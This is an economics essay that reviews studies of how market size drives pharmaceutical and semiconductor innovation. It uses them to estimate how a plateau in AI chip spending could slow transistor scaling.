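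Their estimates of the elasticity ranged from 0.03 to 0.32. They preferred a figure of 0.10 when they assumed the same elasticity for every class of drug. Their headline result is 0.23, the average when they let the elasticity differ between classes. They calculated that one more new drug requires nearly $2.5 billion in additional lifetime revenue, equivalent to $203 million a year for twenty years.

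They compared this with what drugs cost. Developing one cost about 0.8 to 1 billion dollars, including failures, and production and marketing took perhaps half of revenue, so a drug would need sales of 1.6 to 2 billion to break even. That is somewhat less than 2.5 billion but of the same order of magnitude. An elasticity of 0.23 also implies that the next drug needs about 4.3 times (1 divided by 0.23) as much revenue as the average existing one. In the simple model, *k* would be about 3.3, which means that the cost of invention rises very steeply.

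Most other estimates fall between these extremes. Dubois and colleagues review several near 0.5, including Civan and Maloney's estimate of how the number of drugs in development responds to expected prices. Blume-Kohout and Sood found a much larger response to Medicare Part D, which subsidised prescription drugs for elderly Americans. Early-stage clinical trials rose by 2.8 per cent for each 1 per cent of market growth. But trials are an input to invention, and many of the additional ones may fail.

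Dubois and colleagues compared their elasticity of 0.23 with Acemoglu and Linn's 4 and argued that 4 is implausible because it would mean that inventions get cheaper as firms make more of them. But the 4 refers to the potential market, not to revenue, so their objection does not apply. The comparable figure is about 0.9, which means the estimates differ about fourfold, not seventeenfold.

Sampling error explains some of the remaining difference between the estimates. After conversion from potential to actual markets, the margin of error on Acemoglu and Linn's 3.8 alone allows an elasticity from about 0.4 to 1.5, and the conversion itself adds more uncertainty. The period may also matter, because Acemoglu and Linn's data begin in 1970 and those of Dubois and colleagues run to 2007. If new drugs were becoming harder to find, the later data should give a lower elasticity.

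The two teams also measured markets differently. Acemoglu and Linn included everything patients might spend on a drug category, whoever made the drugs. Dubois and colleagues added up the sales of the drugs that companies actually launched, so a single blockbuster makes the market look much larger while adding only one to the count of inventions. This lowers the estimated elasticity unless the population and mortality figures fully correct for it. In an earlier draft, Dubois and colleagues (2011) objected that successful drugs might have inflated Acemoglu and Linn's spending figures. This problem seems less serious because Acemoglu and Linn held spending shares fixed over time.

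Neither estimate is clearly better, and 0.23 and 1 are reasonable low and high values to use. Dubois and colleagues also included a term for each period, so their estimate too measures how research is divided between diseases more directly than how much research is done in total.

### Industries that supply each other

Most firms in the chip industry sell to other firms, whereas drug companies sell to patients. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, Hötte (2023) studied the links among 307 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2012, using one network of the goods they buy from each other and another of the patents they cite. It would be evidence of demand-pull if an industry grew or invented more after its customers grew, and of technology-push if it did so after its suppliers invented more.

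Hötte found support for technology-push and none for demand-pull. Industries whose suppliers had patented more later grew faster and patented more themselves, and these effects were strongest after 2000. Industries whose customers increasingly used their patents invented slightly less, perhaps because their technology had matured.

This is evidence against a strong version of demand-pull, but it is weaker than the evidence the drug studies provide in its favour. Hötte relied on the order in which changes spread through the networks and had no outside event comparable to the ageing of the baby boomers. The study also covers only American manufacturing, so its data might not show a strong response to customers by an American chip-equipment maker that sells mainly to Taiwan and South Korea. A finding that chip makers benefit from their suppliers' inventions also does not show what paid for those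 inventions. Hötte also cites Geroski and Walters (1995), who followed manufacturing over the business cycle and found that output affected innovation but not the reverse.

### From drugs to chips

The drug estimates can't predict whether a foundry will go ahead with a particular process node if its market shrinks, because they average over hundreds of separate projects, while chip making has a few very large ones. Suppose a node costs 20 billion dollars to develop and the foundry expects it to earn 50 billion before that cost. If the market halves, the node will still earn 25 billion and the foundry will go ahead, so the elasticity is zero. If the foundry had expected 30 billion, halving the market would leave it with 15 billion, and it would delay or abandon the node. A firm with few rivals can have a wide margin between expected earnings and development cost because competition hasn't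 reduced its profits.

Counting products may also understate the effect of demand on chips. Dubois and colleagues discuss work by Berry and Waldfogel, who found that larger cities have more restaurants but not correspondingly more newspapers. Their newspapers are better, because a newspaper can spend more on reporting when it spreads the cost over more readers. Similarly, a bigger chip market might pay for a more ambitious process node without increasing the number of nodes, so an economist who only counted nodes would miss the effect of demand.

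If AI companies buy fewer chips, a designer can move engineers from accelerators to phone chips, much as a drug company moves chemists between diseases. The drug elasticities are a fair guide to such shifts. But both kinds of chip use the same process nodes, so the incentive to develop a node depends on the total market. The drug studies measure the response to total market size least well, and Acemoglu and Linn's results without period terms suggest that it may be smaller than the response to shifts between products.

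Drug companies can also predict demand further ahead than chipmakers can. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, and Acemoglu and Linn inferred that drug companies respond to market changes 10 to 20 years in advance. They can look that far ahead because the number of 50-year-olds in 2040 is predictable, unlike the amount AI companies will spend on chips that year. A sudden fall in chip orders would not affect research that firms had already finished, and much of its effect on later research would reach customers only after several years.

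Population ageing also changes a market for decades, while a pause might last only a few years. If a product sells evenly for twenty years and a slump halves its sales in the first five, its lifetime revenue falls by about 18 per cent, discounted at the 5 per cent a year that Dubois and colleagues use. Chips become obsolete faster than drugs. A node that would have earned 80 per cent of its revenue in those five years would lose 40 per cent of its lifetime revenue in the same slump.

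Given these differences, the two elasticities give only a rough range for the effect of a lasting fall in market size. If the market halves, the number of inventions falls to 0.5^ε of its former level, where ε is the elasticity. The table assumes that invention responds at once, that progress is proportional to the number of inventions, and that chip performance would otherwise double every two years. At that rate, performance after five years would be 5.7 times its starting level.

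| Five years with a halved market | Elasticity 0.23 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in inventions per year | 15% | 50% |
| Progress, in years at the normal pace | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Improvement in performance | 4.4-fold | 2.4-fold |

With the lower elasticity, a five-year slump sets progress back by about nine months, and the overhang argument's assumption of steady improvement is nearly right. With the higher elasticity, the setback is two and a half years. But ageing changed drug markets gradually, and neither team observed anything like a sudden halving, so both columns extrapolate far beyond the data.

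Even if AI accounted for half of the chip market, the market would halve only if AI orders stopped completely. If AI orders fell by half, the market would shrink by a quarter, and invention would fall by about 6 per cent with an elasticity of 0.23 and by 25 per cent with an elasticity of 1.

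## What do studies of the chip industry itself find?

Economists who study chips have good records of prices and shipments but poor records of research. Siebert and Zulehner, who work on memory chips, explain that even patents are hard to assign to one generation of chip, so they infer each generation's research cost from how firms behave, since a firm has to earn that cost back to survive.

Most of these studies are about DRAM, the main working memory of computers. DRAM is a standard product, so buyers can easily replace one maker's chip with another's. For decades each generation held four times as many bits as the one before and was named for its capacity. A 4K chip holds 4,096 bits and a 16M chip about 16.8 million.

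These studies have no research data, so they can't provide an elasticity of innovation to market size to compare with the drug estimates of 0.23 and 1. They do contain evidence on how much chipmakers learn from production.

### Push and pull in memory chips

Kim and Lee (2009), in *Measuring the role of technology-push and demand-pull*, tried to measure both forces using annual worldwide DRAM shipments and prices from 1974 to 1998, covering seven generations from 4K to 16M. They concluded that technology-push dominates early in a generation's life, but that its lead shrinks quickly and demand-pull takes over. In their explanation, early buyers want more capacity and care little about price, so firms compete by introducing denser chips. Later buyers have all the capacity they need and compare prices, so firms turn to cutting costs.

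They began by estimating demand. For each generation separately, they fitted an equation of this form:

log(market share ÷ share of outside alternatives) = *v* × density − *w* × price + an effect of the chip's age

Here *v* is the weight that buyers give to density and *w* the weight they give to price. Kim and Lee then compared a new generation with the old one. Let A be the gain in quality and Δp the extra price. Leaving out a term for fixed costs, their definitions come to

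push = A − (*w*/*v*) × Δp

pull = A − (1/*v*) × Δp

push − pull = (1 − *w*) × Δp/*v*

Both definitions use only the demand estimates, not research spending, production costs or patents. The conclusion therefore depends on how well *v* and *w* capture what buyers wanted.

The estimate of *v* does not measure how much buyers valued density. A 4K chip always holds 4,096 bits, so density never changes within a generation, and *v* × density is a constant. This constant acts as the intercept of the equation and reflects how well that generation sold overall. To measure the value buyers placed on density, Kim and Lee would have had to put chips of different densities into one equation.

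They report that *v* fell from 718 for the 4K chip to −0.27 for the 16M chip, and they take this as a sign that buyers had become satisfied with existing density. Five of the seven values are negative, which, taken literally, would mean that buyers preferred less memory. If density is in megabits, the constants range only from about 2.8 to −4.4. The fall in *v* looks so large mostly because the constant for the 16M chip is divided by a density 4,096 times that of the 4K chip.

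Kim and Lee also report that buyers became more sensitive to price, based on a rise in *w* from 0.001 to 0.389. But *w* measures the response to a change of one dollar per megabit, which was less than a thousandth of the average price of 4K memory and about a fifth of the average price of 16M memory. Multiplying each coefficient by that generation's average price gives the approximate percentage change in relative sales when the price changes by 1 per cent. Kim and Lee published the figures needed for this calculation but did not make it.

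| Generation | Average price, dollars per megabit | Price coefficient (*w*) | Coefficient × average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 1,228 | 0.001 | 1.2 |
| 16K | 647 | 0.002 | 1.3 |
| 64K | 413 | 0.003 | 1.2 |
| 256K | 75 | 0.012 | 0.9 |
| 1M | 16.69 | 0.057 | 1.0 |
| 4M | 17.42 | 0.046 | 0.8 |
| 16M | 4.71 | 0.389 | 1.8 |

The coefficient rises almost 400-fold, but the proportional response stays between 0.8 and 1.3 for six generations and, if anything, drifts downwards. Only the 16M chip is higher, and its figure is based on eight annual observations. The early figures are also imprecise because Kim and Lee rounded the coefficients to three decimals, so the true value for the 4K chip could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.8. These numbers don't rule out some increase in price sensitivity, but they don't show the steady rise that Kim and Lee's argument depends on.

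Another problem with the comparison of push and pull is that its result depends on the unit of price, because the definition of pull subtracts a price in dollars from a quality that is not in dollars. By the formula above, push exceeds pull whenever *w* is less than 1 (and *v* is positive). All seven estimates of *w* are below 1, so pull should never overtake push. But if Kim and Lee had measured prices in dollars per kilobit, every *w* would be 1,024 times as large. All seven would then be about 1 or more, and pull would exceed push almost everywhere.

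Kim and Lee's main evidence is an L-shaped curve, in which push starts far ahead of pull and the gap then closes. They estimated one *v* and one *w* for each generation, so over a generation's life the gap can change only with Δp. New memory chips start out much more expensive per bit than the previous generation, and the difference soon shrinks. The L-shape therefore seems to reflect the rapid fall in new chips' prices, which would occur under either push or pull.

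### Learning from production

DRAM prices fell partly because manufacturers got better at making each chip. Learning by doing means that unit costs fall as production accumulates, and in chipmaking this happens mostly through fewer defects. As much as 90 per cent of a new chip's early output may be faulty, but this can fall below 10 per cent as the factory gains experience. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, cite an estimate that losses from faulty chips made up roughly 80 per cent of the cost of making 64K chips in 1982.

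The usual equation is

unit cost = *k* × E^(−b)

where E is cumulative output, *k* is a constant and b measures the strength of learning. Every doubling of E multiplies cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts cost by 20 per cent, and economists call this a learning rate of 20 per cent.

For years the standard estimate of the learning rate for chips was 28 per cent. Irwin and Klenow traced it to a 1974 article in *Business Week* and a government study that had only compared average prices with total output between 1964 and 1975. They sought a better estimate using quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992.

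Like Kim and Lee, Irwin and Klenow had no cost data. They inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a standard model in which firms with larger shares charge higher markups. Accounting for markups matters because a new memory chip often has only one maker at first and as many as twenty competitors later. With the price sensitivity they assumed, a sole maker would charge 2.25 times its cost, while ten equal competitors would charge about 1.06 times theirs, so the price would fall by more than half even if no maker had learned to lower its costs.

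After allowing for markups, they found an average learning rate of 20 per cent. Their more precise set of estimates ranged from 14 to 29 per cent across generations. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, which also uses quarterly DRAM data, finds lower rates after allowing for each firm making several products. It also finds that firms learn most at the start of a chip's life.

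Firms also learned from one another. Each chip a competitor made added about 0.3 times as much to a firm's experience as a chip the firm made itself. A firm that had made 100 million chips while its competitors made 500 million would therefore have the experience of making about 250 million, 150 million of it from competitors. It made no difference whether the competitors were in the same country. If one country's chipmakers lost orders, they would still learn from production elsewhere, though less per chip than from their own.

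Irwin and Klenow found that production experience with one generation of chips helped substantially with the next in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. Seven firms successfully entered the market at the 64K generation without having made the earlier chips. If a slump keeps firms from gaining production experience, the loss would therefore raise the cost of current chips more than it would delay the next ones. This is some evidence against the long-lasting feedback from production to invention that Kline and Rosenberg's argument implies, although the number of chips produced may not reflect what engineers learn about new designs.

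The learning curve also limits how much a slump can raise costs. A chip might cost 10 dollars after the first 100 million units, with factories making another 100 million a year. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, its cost falls to 6.40 dollars after three years. If output halves at the start of that period, the cost falls only to 7.45 dollars, 16 per cent more. Even if output stayed halved permanently, the chip would never be more than 25 per cent more expensive, because cumulative output would always be at least half of what it would otherwise have been.

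Irwin and Klenow's estimates apply only once a chip is in production. Their method gives each firm a fixed starting level, which absorbs the effect of any research the firm did before production began. The estimates therefore can't show whether higher sales lead a firm to develop the next generation sooner.

### Is it output or just time?

Costs might also have fallen because time passed. Equipment improves, scientists publish, and ideas arrive from other industries however much a particular factory produces. In most data these effects are very hard to separate from learning. Output usually grows at a fairly steady rate, so cumulative output grows at the same rate and its logarithm rises in a straight line, as a simple time trend does.

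If output grows by 40 per cent a year and unit cost falls by 15 per cent a year, the fall in cost fits perfectly with either a learning rate of about 28 per cent and no effect of time, or a steady improvement of 15 per cent a year that does not depend on output. As long as output keeps growing at 40 per cent, both explanations predict that cost will fall by 56 per cent in the next five years.

The two forecasts diverge if output stops growing, which is the case that matters for AI spending. If cost depends only on time, it still falls by 56 per cent in five years. If it depends only on cumulative production, it falls by just 35 per cent, because each year's production adds a smaller fraction to the total. Data from the years of steady growth cannot show which forecast is right.

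Irwin and Klenow's estimates of learning rates can be unstable for individual chips. When they added a time trend, the average rate hardly changed, at 18 per cent, but the rate for the 1M chip dropped from 18 to 1 per cent and the rate for the 4M chip rose from 19 to 32 per cent.

Reverse causation is a problem here too, since lower costs lead to lower prices and higher sales. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) explains its approach using a simple model of this problem by the economist William Nordhaus. In a hypothetical industry, firms learn nothing from production, but costs fall by about 10 per cent a year for outside reasons. Demand would grow by 20 per cent a year at constant prices, and each 1 per cent cut in price raises sales by a further 1.8 per cent. Output then grows by about 45 per cent a year. An economist who compared costs with cumulative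 output would find a learning rate of about 18 per cent, even though the true rate is zero.

Lafond and colleagues avoided both problems by studying American military production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what they needed at the front, with little regard for price. Production of many items climbed steeply and then dropped, so cumulative output was less closely correlated with time. Ford, for example, began making one model of armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut back sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car continued to fall after the cutback.

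Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of records. The first covers the hours of labour per unit for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles, counting some aircraft separately for each plant. The time trend accounted for 33 per cent of the fall in labour, and experience for the rest. The second set gives early and late unit costs for 523 military products, and time accounted for 60 per cent of the fall in cost. The third consists of price indices for branches of the War Department, and time accounted for 54 per cent of the fall in prices. They concluded that experience and outside progress had contributed roughly equally.

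After controlling for time, estimated learning rates were well below the usual 20 per cent. The coefficients imply that each doubling of cumulative output cut labour by about 14 per cent, unit costs by about 4 per cent and contract prices by about 7 per cent. The result for contract prices is fragile, because the effect of experience disappeared when each branch had its own time trend. The labour result held in the same test.

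If the two causes contributed equally to falling chip costs, the industry in the earlier example would cut its costs by about 46 per cent over five years of level output, compared with 56 per cent if output kept growing. Costs would fall significantly less, but most of the improvement would still happen.

The even split does not correspond to a split between demand-pull and technology-push. Lafond and colleagues had no data on research spending for individual products. If companies did more research on the products they made in large numbers, some of the benefit of that research would appear as experience. The government also greatly increased military research during the war, and any improvement that helped all products alike would appear in the time trend, even though war spending had funded it. Lafond and colleagues tried adding total war production to their equations and found no consistent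 effect, but a few years of data provide only limited evidence.

Wartime factories also made large numbers of nearly fixed designs, as a memory plant does when it improves its yield on one generation of chip. Developing a new process node, however, requires engineers to make something nobody has made before, and the wartime records contain little evidence about how demand affects that work.

### Inventions made by the customers

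Customers in the chip industry invent as well as buy, but the studies of DRAM treat them only as a source of sales. In *The magnitude of innovation by demand in a sectoral system*, Adams, Fontana and Malerba (2013) measured how much semiconductor invention came from firms that use chips in their own products, such as makers of computers, phones and cars.

One study examined 105,318 American patents on semiconductor devices, applied for between 1984 and 2003, and sorted the 3,644 organisations that held them by main line of business. Firms that used chips held more of the patents than specialised chip companies. Patenting varied widely between groups of users, and consumer electronics was among the most active.

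Adams and his co-authors then looked at joint patents, 2,062 research alliances and 1,010 new chip companies. Users worked with chip firms and with one another. People from user industries founded some of the new companies, and these survived longer on average than those founded by people from the chip industry.

Customers often know things that a chip company does not, such as how much heat a phone's case can shed or which functions the next model will need, and this knowledge is hard to write down and hand over. As chips spread into consumer products in the 1980s and 1990s, more buyers wanted designs of their own. Better design software and the rise of foundries made it practical for them to do some of the designing.

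The users' share depends heavily on who counts as a user. Adams and colleagues counted IBM, Philips and Samsung as users because chips were not their main business, although all three had made chips themselves, but assigned the patents of separate chip subsidiaries to the chip industry. A stricter definition would have given users a smaller share. The study also counted every patent equally. It left out patent classes for materials and manufacturing processes, so it is much more informative about chip design than about transistor scaling.

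When a computer maker designs a better chip, it responds to its own needs, as in demand-pull, and supplies technical knowledge, as in technology-push, so neither theory fully describes this kind of invention. Chip sales need not fund the research either. When IBM worked on chips, its computer customers helped pay for the research. Similarly, an AI company that designs its own accelerators pays for chip research from its own revenue or its investors' money. A fall in AI income could therefore reduce chip research inside AI companies even before it reduced their orders from chipmakers.

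### Did AMD make Intel innovate more?

Competition may also affect how much research a given level of sales supports. A firm with competitors has a reason to stay ahead of them, but competition also lowers the profit it can expect from a better chip. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms with market power could be the better innovators.

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) studies personal computer processors, a market that Intel dominated and in which AMD was its main competitor. It models the two firms choosing prices and research spending while customers decide whether to buy now or wait for something better and cheaper. Goettler and Gordon fitted the model to the industry, then calculated what would have happened without AMD.

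"Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?" estimates that without AMD, the rate of improvement in chip quality would have been 4.2 per cent higher, but higher prices would have cost consumers about 12 billion dollars a year. If chip quality normally doubled every two years, the faster rate would make chips only about 8 per cent better after five years. Anyone who looked only at price-performance could have missed this gain because Intel's markup would also have been higher.

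The result makes sense because processors last for years. Once most people own a computer, Intel can sell them a new processor only if it is clearly better than their old one, so a monopolist competes with its own past products. Without AMD, Intel would also have earned more from each upgrade. In an earlier version of the paper, Goettler and Gordon calculated that shutting AMD out of half the market would have left consumers better off in the long run, because the benefits of faster innovation compound.

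These numbers come from a model of two firms and can't be checked against observations of an industry without AMD. The direction of the effect also depends on the market. In the same model, Goettler and Gordon found that competition increases innovation when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price, or when the market is growing fast. The market for AI accelerators has recently grown very fast, so competition among chip designers may well be speeding up progress there. If AI spending levelled off and buyers became more careful about price, the same competition could start to discourage research, on top of any effect of lower sales.

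## What happens to transistor scaling if research effort stops growing?

The DRAM studies followed chips that were already in production, but whether the next generation arrives on time depends on research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured this research effort directly, comparing chip companies' total research spending since 1971 with Moore's law. They found that by 2014 the industry needed more than 18 times as much research effort to double the number of transistors on a chip as in the early 1970s. The journal version (2020) gives the same figure.

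"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 chip equipment makers worldwide by the average income of American men with a university degree. For example, if graduates earn $50,000 a year, a research budget of $1 billion counts as 20,000 researchers. This is an effective number of researchers rather than a headcount, because part of the money pays for machines and materials. A growing economy can spend more on research every year without devoting more people to it, and dividing by the wage removes that kind of growth.

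Bloom and colleagues assumed that the number of transistors on a processor had grown at a steady, continuously compounded rate of 35 per cent a year (about 42 per cent from one year to the next), which doubles it every two years. They did not measure progress year by year. They treated the count as a measure of density, although it can also rise because chips get larger.

They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by research effort. Since they held growth constant and effort rose 18-fold, productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year. The industry therefore had to double its effort about every ten years to keep Moore's law going.

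The 18-fold figure depends on which research is counted. At Intel, for example, semiconductors accounted for 75 per cent of patents in 1970 but only 8 per cent in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's research budget by the share of its patents in semiconductors, effort rose only 8-fold. When they counted all research spending by specialised chip companies, but gave less weight to conglomerates and newer memory makers, it rose 26-fold. For Intel alone, the increase was 347-fold, but this mostly reflects the company's growth, since it did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

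Missing data could also exaggerate the rise in research effort. If the records omit early research by companies that later disappeared, they understate effort in 1971. Bloom and colleagues included Fairchild and National Semiconductor to reduce this error, but acknowledge that some may remain.

### How quickly does progress get harder?

Bloom and colleagues interpret these trends with an equation from growth theory:

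growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

Here A is chip density, S is research effort and α is a constant. The diminishing returns parameter β measures how much harder progress becomes as density rises. With a constant number of researchers, density can keep growing at the same percentage rate forever if β is zero, but its growth rate falls each year if β is positive.

For growth to stay constant, effort has to rise just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, so

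growth rate of A = growth rate of S ÷ β

Research effort grows about 7 per cent a year and density 35 per cent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. Each doubling of density therefore means the next one takes about 15 per cent more research effort, since 2^0.2 is about 1.15.

By this measure, diminishing returns in chips are mild. Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and later lowered it to 3.1, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Their highest estimate for corn was 7.2. They call the value for chips the smallest of their cases, although one of their two estimates for cotton is −0.9.

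β depends on how progress is measured, which limits what comparisons between sectors can show. Counting the transistors that fit along one edge of a square of silicon, instead of in the whole square, gives a number that grows at only 17.5 per cent a year. The same research effort then gives a β of 0.4 instead of 0.2, although the research is no harder. The choice of measure does not affect forecasts of density, but it means that β values of 0.2 for chips and 7.2 for corn do not show that improving corn is 36 times as hard as improving chips.

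According to Bloom and colleagues, research productivity in chips fell so fast despite the low β because research effort grew faster there than elsewhere, which used up the easier improvements sooner. They suggest that companies kept raising their research budgets because chips are useful almost everywhere, so demand for better ones was growing quickly. This is a demand-pull explanation of the industry's heavy research effort, which they offer as plausible but don't test. The β in their equation describes the technical side, namely how much progress that research produced.

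### Flat, halved and quartered effort

The equation also gives a forecast for the case in which effort stops growing. Set today's density to 1 and hold effort at a fraction *s* of its present level. If density is now growing at 35 per cent a year, solving the equation gives, after *t* years,

density = (1 + β × s × 0.35 × t)^(1/β)

With flat effort, *s* is 1. After five years the expression in brackets is 1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 5, or 1.35, and raising it to the fifth power gives 4.5. Density would be 4.5 times its present level, compared with 5.8 times if effort had kept growing and the trend had continued. It would be 2.2 times as high as now with half of today's effort, and 1.5 times as high with a quarter.

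If research effort stopped growing, transistor density would at first fall only slightly behind its past trend. After five years, it would be about nine months behind, its growth rate would have fallen from 35 to 26 per cent, and it would take 2.7 years to double instead of two. But the gap would keep growing, and after twenty years density would be about 80 times its present level, compared with about 1,100 times under the old trend.

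Cutting research effort slows transistor scaling much sooner than holding it constant does. If effort halves, the industry loses 2.7 years of progress over five years. An overhang argument that assumes steady hardware progress during a five-year pause is therefore nearly right if research budgets stop growing, but badly wrong if they halve.

Research effort falls if the budget stays constant in dollars while wages rise. If graduate wages rise by 4 per cent a year, then after five years a frozen budget pays for about 18 per cent fewer researchers, and transistor density has risen 4.0-fold instead of 4.5-fold.

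These forecasts depend little on which measure of industry research is right. The 8-fold rise in effort implies a β of about 0.14, so density after five years of flat effort would be 4.8 times its present level. The 26-fold rise implies a β of about 0.22, which gives 4.4 times. Even the figure for Intel alone, which implies a β of 0.39, gives 3.8 times.

The results for halved and quartered effort depend much more on another assumption, that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress at any given moment. If researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling their number less than doubles progress. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and allow for it by replacing S with S^λ, where λ is usually below 1. Bloom and colleagues used a λ of 1, partly because wages already adjust for less talented recruits and partly because there was no agreed alternative. The survey *Estimating Idea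 Production* (2024) describes an analysis by Sequeira and Neves that combined many earlier estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns to more research at a given time.

The two trends in Bloom and colleagues' data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so a λ of 0.75 with a β of 0.15 fits the history of Moore's law just as well as a λ of 1 with a β of 0.2. The two pairs give similar results for flat effort, but with λ at 0.75, halving effort reduces the current rate of progress by only 41 per cent. If λ were as low as 0.23, the lower of the elasticities from the drug studies, density would still rise 4.2-fold in five years with half the effort.

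Duplication could matter more in a sudden slump than it did over the decades of growth. Bloom and colleagues expect λ to be lower in the short run, because an industry that tried to double its research in a single year would waste much of the money. The same reasoning suggests that companies making sudden cuts could start with duplicated or unpromising projects, although they might also cut the projects furthest from producing revenue.

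### If scaling has already slowed

The effort data end in 2014, before AI accelerators became a large business, and scaling has since slowed. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) puts the doubling time of transistor density at more than three years. Doubling every three years means growth of 23 per cent a year.

Slower growth implies a higher β unless effort has slowed too. If effort still grows at 6.8 per cent a year, β is now about 0.3. If effort has grown faster during the AI boom, β is higher. A pessimistic case is a β of 1, close to what Bloom and colleagues found when they compared the research and sales of American companies in general. In that case, constant effort adds the same number of transistors every year, so density rises linearly.

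| Density after five years, as a multiple of today's | On trend | Flat effort | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth 35% a year, β = 0.2, λ = 1 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Growth 35% a year, β = 0.15, λ = 0.75 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Growth 23% a year, β = 0.3, λ = 1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Growth 23% a year, β = 1, λ = 1 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

A lower growth rate makes the absolute loss smaller, because there is less progress to lose. In the third row, halving research effort means the industry misses out on less than one further doubling of density. If chips now improve mainly in other ways, research on density also matters less to buyers than it used to.

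A higher β reduces density growth most when effort is flat. When effort falls to a quarter, density grows so little in five years that improving it barely gets harder, so the last two rows give the same result.

### Did progress depend on the extra effort?

Bloom and colleagues calculate research productivity by dividing progress by research effort, and critics have disputed both measures. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, points out that the result for chips depends on what counts as an idea. If each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because the number of transistors added to a chip each year grew more than a million-fold over the period.

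This is a good objection to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it does not affect the forecast. With a β of 0.2, the equation itself implies that the number of transistors added per researcher rises enormously as density grows, so both descriptions fit the same curve. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* similarly questioned the use of constant exponential growth as the benchmark. That is a fair question for the economy as a whole, but the overhang argument assumes exponential progress in chips, so exponential growth is the relevant benchmark here.

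Guzey and colleagues also tried to show that the rise in effort could disappear. They started from Bloom and colleagues' lower estimate, an 8-fold rise. Semiconductor research now also covers solar cells, sensors and other devices, so they supposed that only half of it still served transistor density, which reduced the rise to 4-fold. They then supposed that the most gifted engineers had moved to software, making the average researcher a quarter as productive, and that older, more bureaucratic companies had halved productivity again. With these changes, effort in 2014 would be half of what it was in 1971.

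They call this exercise hypothetical and think it implausible that the required effort stayed constant. The largest step is the supposed fall in talent, which rests on a study of how often mathematically gifted young people later obtained patents and doctorates. That is thin evidence, but they are right that wages are a poor way to adjust for talent. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only about 1.2 times the average for male graduates.

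The four adjustments are not equally relevant to a forecast about spending. If half of the research had nothing to do with density, it should not count, and a 4-fold rise in research effort would give a β of about 0.09. With flat effort, density would then rise 5.1-fold in five years. But if the industry needs more money because its best engineers left or its managers became slower, a frozen budget would slow progress even if ideas were no harder to find.

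Bloom and colleagues replied by asking whether anyone really believes that as many researchers of constant quality were working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. That is a strong reply to the claim that research effort did not rise, but it doesn't show that progress depended on the rise. Because they fixed the growth rate at 35 per cent, any increase in spending lowers measured productivity by the same factor, even if the money was wasted. A proponent of pure technology-push could say that density would have grown as fast with half the researchers, and that companies spent more simply because they were earning more.

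Competition makes this unlikely in its extreme form, since a company that could keep up with its rivals on half the research budget would have kept the difference as profit. But companies may still duplicate a good deal of each other's work. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, which uses US Census Bureau manufacturing data from 1976 to 2018, finds that the returns to research rose sharply and that companies' innovations became obsolete faster as technological rivalry increased. If chip companies spend much of their research money trying to overtake one another, they could all cut their budgets and lose less progress than a λ of 1 implies.

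*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* tracked patenting by all American companies over 45 years and found that average patents per unit of research input rose. This is some evidence against a general decline in inventiveness. But the average covers every kind of company, and a patent may have nothing to do with making transistors smaller, so the finding is only weak evidence about β for chips.

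Bloom and colleagues note that a discovery in materials science might improve chips without appearing in any chip company's budget. Such outside help would have raised measured research productivity, so it cannot explain the decline they found. But it does matter if chip companies' research effort stops growing, because discoveries in other fields could still improve chips.

Suppose that outside discoveries make chip researchers 7 per cent more productive every year. Effort and outside help together then grow by 14 per cent a year, and β must be 0.4 for density to grow at 35 per cent a year. If effort stops growing but the discoveries continue, density rises 4.6-fold in five years, almost the same as the 4.5-fold rise without outside help. After twenty years, density is about 135 times its present level instead of 80 times, and its growth rate falls towards 17.5 per cent a year instead of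 zero. We cannot tell the two cases apart using past data, because effort, density and outside knowledge all grew steadily together. Studies of learning by doing had the same difficulty separating the effects of output from those of time.

### How much would a spending plateau matter?

*Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post, argues that funding cannot sustain the recent growth in AI training compute beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. One commenter reasoned that improvements in hardware efficiency would then drop to near zero, because better hardware requires exponentially growing research and a plateau in chip spending would also bring a plateau in research spending at companies such as Nvidia. The post's author thought the long trend in price-performance might well continue, as it had for decades, even though nobody could say in advance what would sustain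 it.

With flat effort, the equation predicts a gradual decline in growth. The commenter is right that a steady percentage rate of progress has needed growing effort, but "near zero" greatly overstates the slowdown. In the slower case, where density now doubles every three years and β is 0.3, density would reach 11 times its present level after fifteen years of flat effort, compared with 32 times on trend. That is average growth of about 17 per cent a year, within the range of 10 to 20 per cent a year that another participant in the discussion expected for density through 2045.

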